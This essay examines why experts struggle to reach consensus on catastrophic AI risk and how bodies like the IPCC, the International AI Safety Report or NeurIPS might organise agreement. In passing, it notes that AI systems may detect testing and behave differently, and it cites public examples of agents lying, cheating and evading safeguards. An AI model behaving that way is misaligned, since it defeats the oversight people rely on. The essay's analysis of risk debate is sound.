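The dispute over AI catastrophe most resembles the one over reactors before 1979, except that engineers agreed on how a reactor works. Russell, Kahneman and colleagues (2023) observed that AI researchers had no consensus even about how extreme risks arise. Without that consensus, experts can't easily break the danger into parts and test each one, as biologists did. An AI system, unlike a bacterium, may also be able to detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

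Organised doubt is also harder to recognise in AI than in climate science. Fossil-fuel companies paid for campaigns against climate science, but an outsider could see that the contrarians had little standing among researchers. *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists* compared 224 climate scientists with 224 contrarians and found that the scientists had 17 times the citation authority among other authors in the field. Comparing citations wouldn't help an outsider judge between Hinton and LeCun, because AI researchers cite both heavily.

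Ajeya Cotra argues on the blog Planned Obsolescence that science is slow by design. Like a court that refuses to hear rumours, it excludes some evidence that a perfect reasoner would use, so that people with very different priors can accept what remains. She notes that a consensus on warming took about eighty years to form after Arrhenius's estimate. Researchers may not have that long to settle questions about AI, which also changes while they study it. METR had software developers work with and without AI tools from early 2025, and the tools seemed to slow them down a little. When its researchers tried the experiment again with tools from late 2025, the design failed because developers dropped out or changed their tasks to avoid working without AI.

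Cotra nevertheless thinks speed could help. People once argued about whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run without supervision, and people have since done all three. Researchers also have thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and evading safeguards. She doesn't expect a case as solid as the one against tobacco, but she thinks scientists have a chance of agreeing on enough in time to justify serious technical standards.

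Her examples support the modest version of that hope. Events have answered questions about what people would do with AI, but not whether agents that cheat in tests would ever cause a catastrophe. Hinton and LeCun drew different conclusions even from the break-in at Hugging Face. Rapid progress supplies more evidence each year but makes the previous year's evidence less relevant, much as changes after each accident made it harder to work out how often reactors fail.

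Soares and Yudkowsky treat the disagreement itself as a warning. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that experts in a mature field don't disagree this much about how a machine works. They say practically every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that nuclear war could be a global catastrophe. In their view, immaturity is reassuring in most fields but not in AI. People who don't understand atoms can't build an atomic bomb, but AI developers can make their systems more capable without understanding how they work.

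They accept that disagreement doesn't prove them right. It is also weaker evidence of an immature field than they suggest. Climate scientists had sound physics and still couldn't narrow their main estimate for forty years, because some quantities are hard to estimate precisely. They argue more convincingly that if people can build something before they understand it, a lack of agreement about its dangers is no reason to think it safe.

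### The bias in famous cases

Arrhenius is famous because he turned out to be right. Suppose scientists of his day issued 100 speculative warnings and five proved correct. If historians mostly write about those five, readers will conclude that such warnings are usually right, when 95% were wrong. Sceptics can make the same mistake by generalising from recombinant DNA, which is well known partly because so many eminent people worried about something that never happened.

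Disputes that were settled are easier to write about than disputes that faded when people lost interest. A list of settled cases can show which kinds of evidence helped, but not how often such disputes get settled. To find that out, a researcher would have to list the disputes that were open in a given year, say 1975, before learning what became of them.

### Can anyone organise agreement?

Several bodies now try to do for AI some of what the IPCC does for climate. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, first appeared in full in January 2025, with 96 experts and the backing of 30 countries. A second edition followed in February 2026. The report mainly aims to summarise evidence, and it describes the competing positions where experts disagree. On whether people might lose control of AI, the 2025 edition reported that some experts found this implausible, some thought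 it likely, and others thought it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This presents the disagreement honestly, but readers can't tell how many experts hold each position.

In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) considers the report the best summary available but argues that no institution is responsible for forming a consensus. He wants NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, to do this. It could set up a standing working group, invite papers that try to resolve conflicting evidence, and hold debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference. He would start with technical questions, such as which safety tests are reliable and whether the computing power used to train a model is a good way to decide which models to regulate.

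Bommasani responds to the charge that AI researchers are too divided by saying that climate scientists disagreed fiercely too. The comparison is only partly fair, because climate scientists had a shared theory and a growing record to help them. He is more convincing when he says that opponents can agree on how to reduce their uncertainty, since worried and sceptical researchers could both want better tests. NeurIPS also depends heavily on money from AI companies, but Bommasani thinks it can manage this with conflict-of-interest rules, as it already does when reviewing papers.

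Bommasani also reports a criticism of the IPCC that matters more for AI, which is that a body seeking consensus tends to focus on expected outcomes, where agreement is possible, and may play down extreme ones. Experts on AI disagree most about the extreme risks, so a successful consensus process could give governments the least information on the question they most need answered.

Another objection is that such bodies produce agreed wording without agreed beliefs. IPCC authors discuss their differences instead of voting. Government delegates then go through the summary line by line, though scientists can veto changes that misstate the evidence. According to IISD's *Summary report, 26 July* (2021), the approval session for the 2021 summary ran until 6 August. The agreed wording can cover a wide range of opinion, since "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale means any probability up to 33%. A panel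 on AI whose members put the probability of extinction anywhere from 1% to 30% could therefore agree unanimously that it was unlikely, even though the highest odds were 42 times the lowest.

Agreed wording still has some value, because governments can negotiate from a text that none of them disputes. To find out whether beliefs had also changed, a panel could privately ask its members for a probability before their first meeting and after their last, and publish both sets of answers anonymously. It could ask for their independent impressions as well as their overall beliefs, since the two may differ widely. Soares and Yudkowsky write that Hinton's own estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone is above 50%, while the figure he usually gives in public is 10% to 20%.
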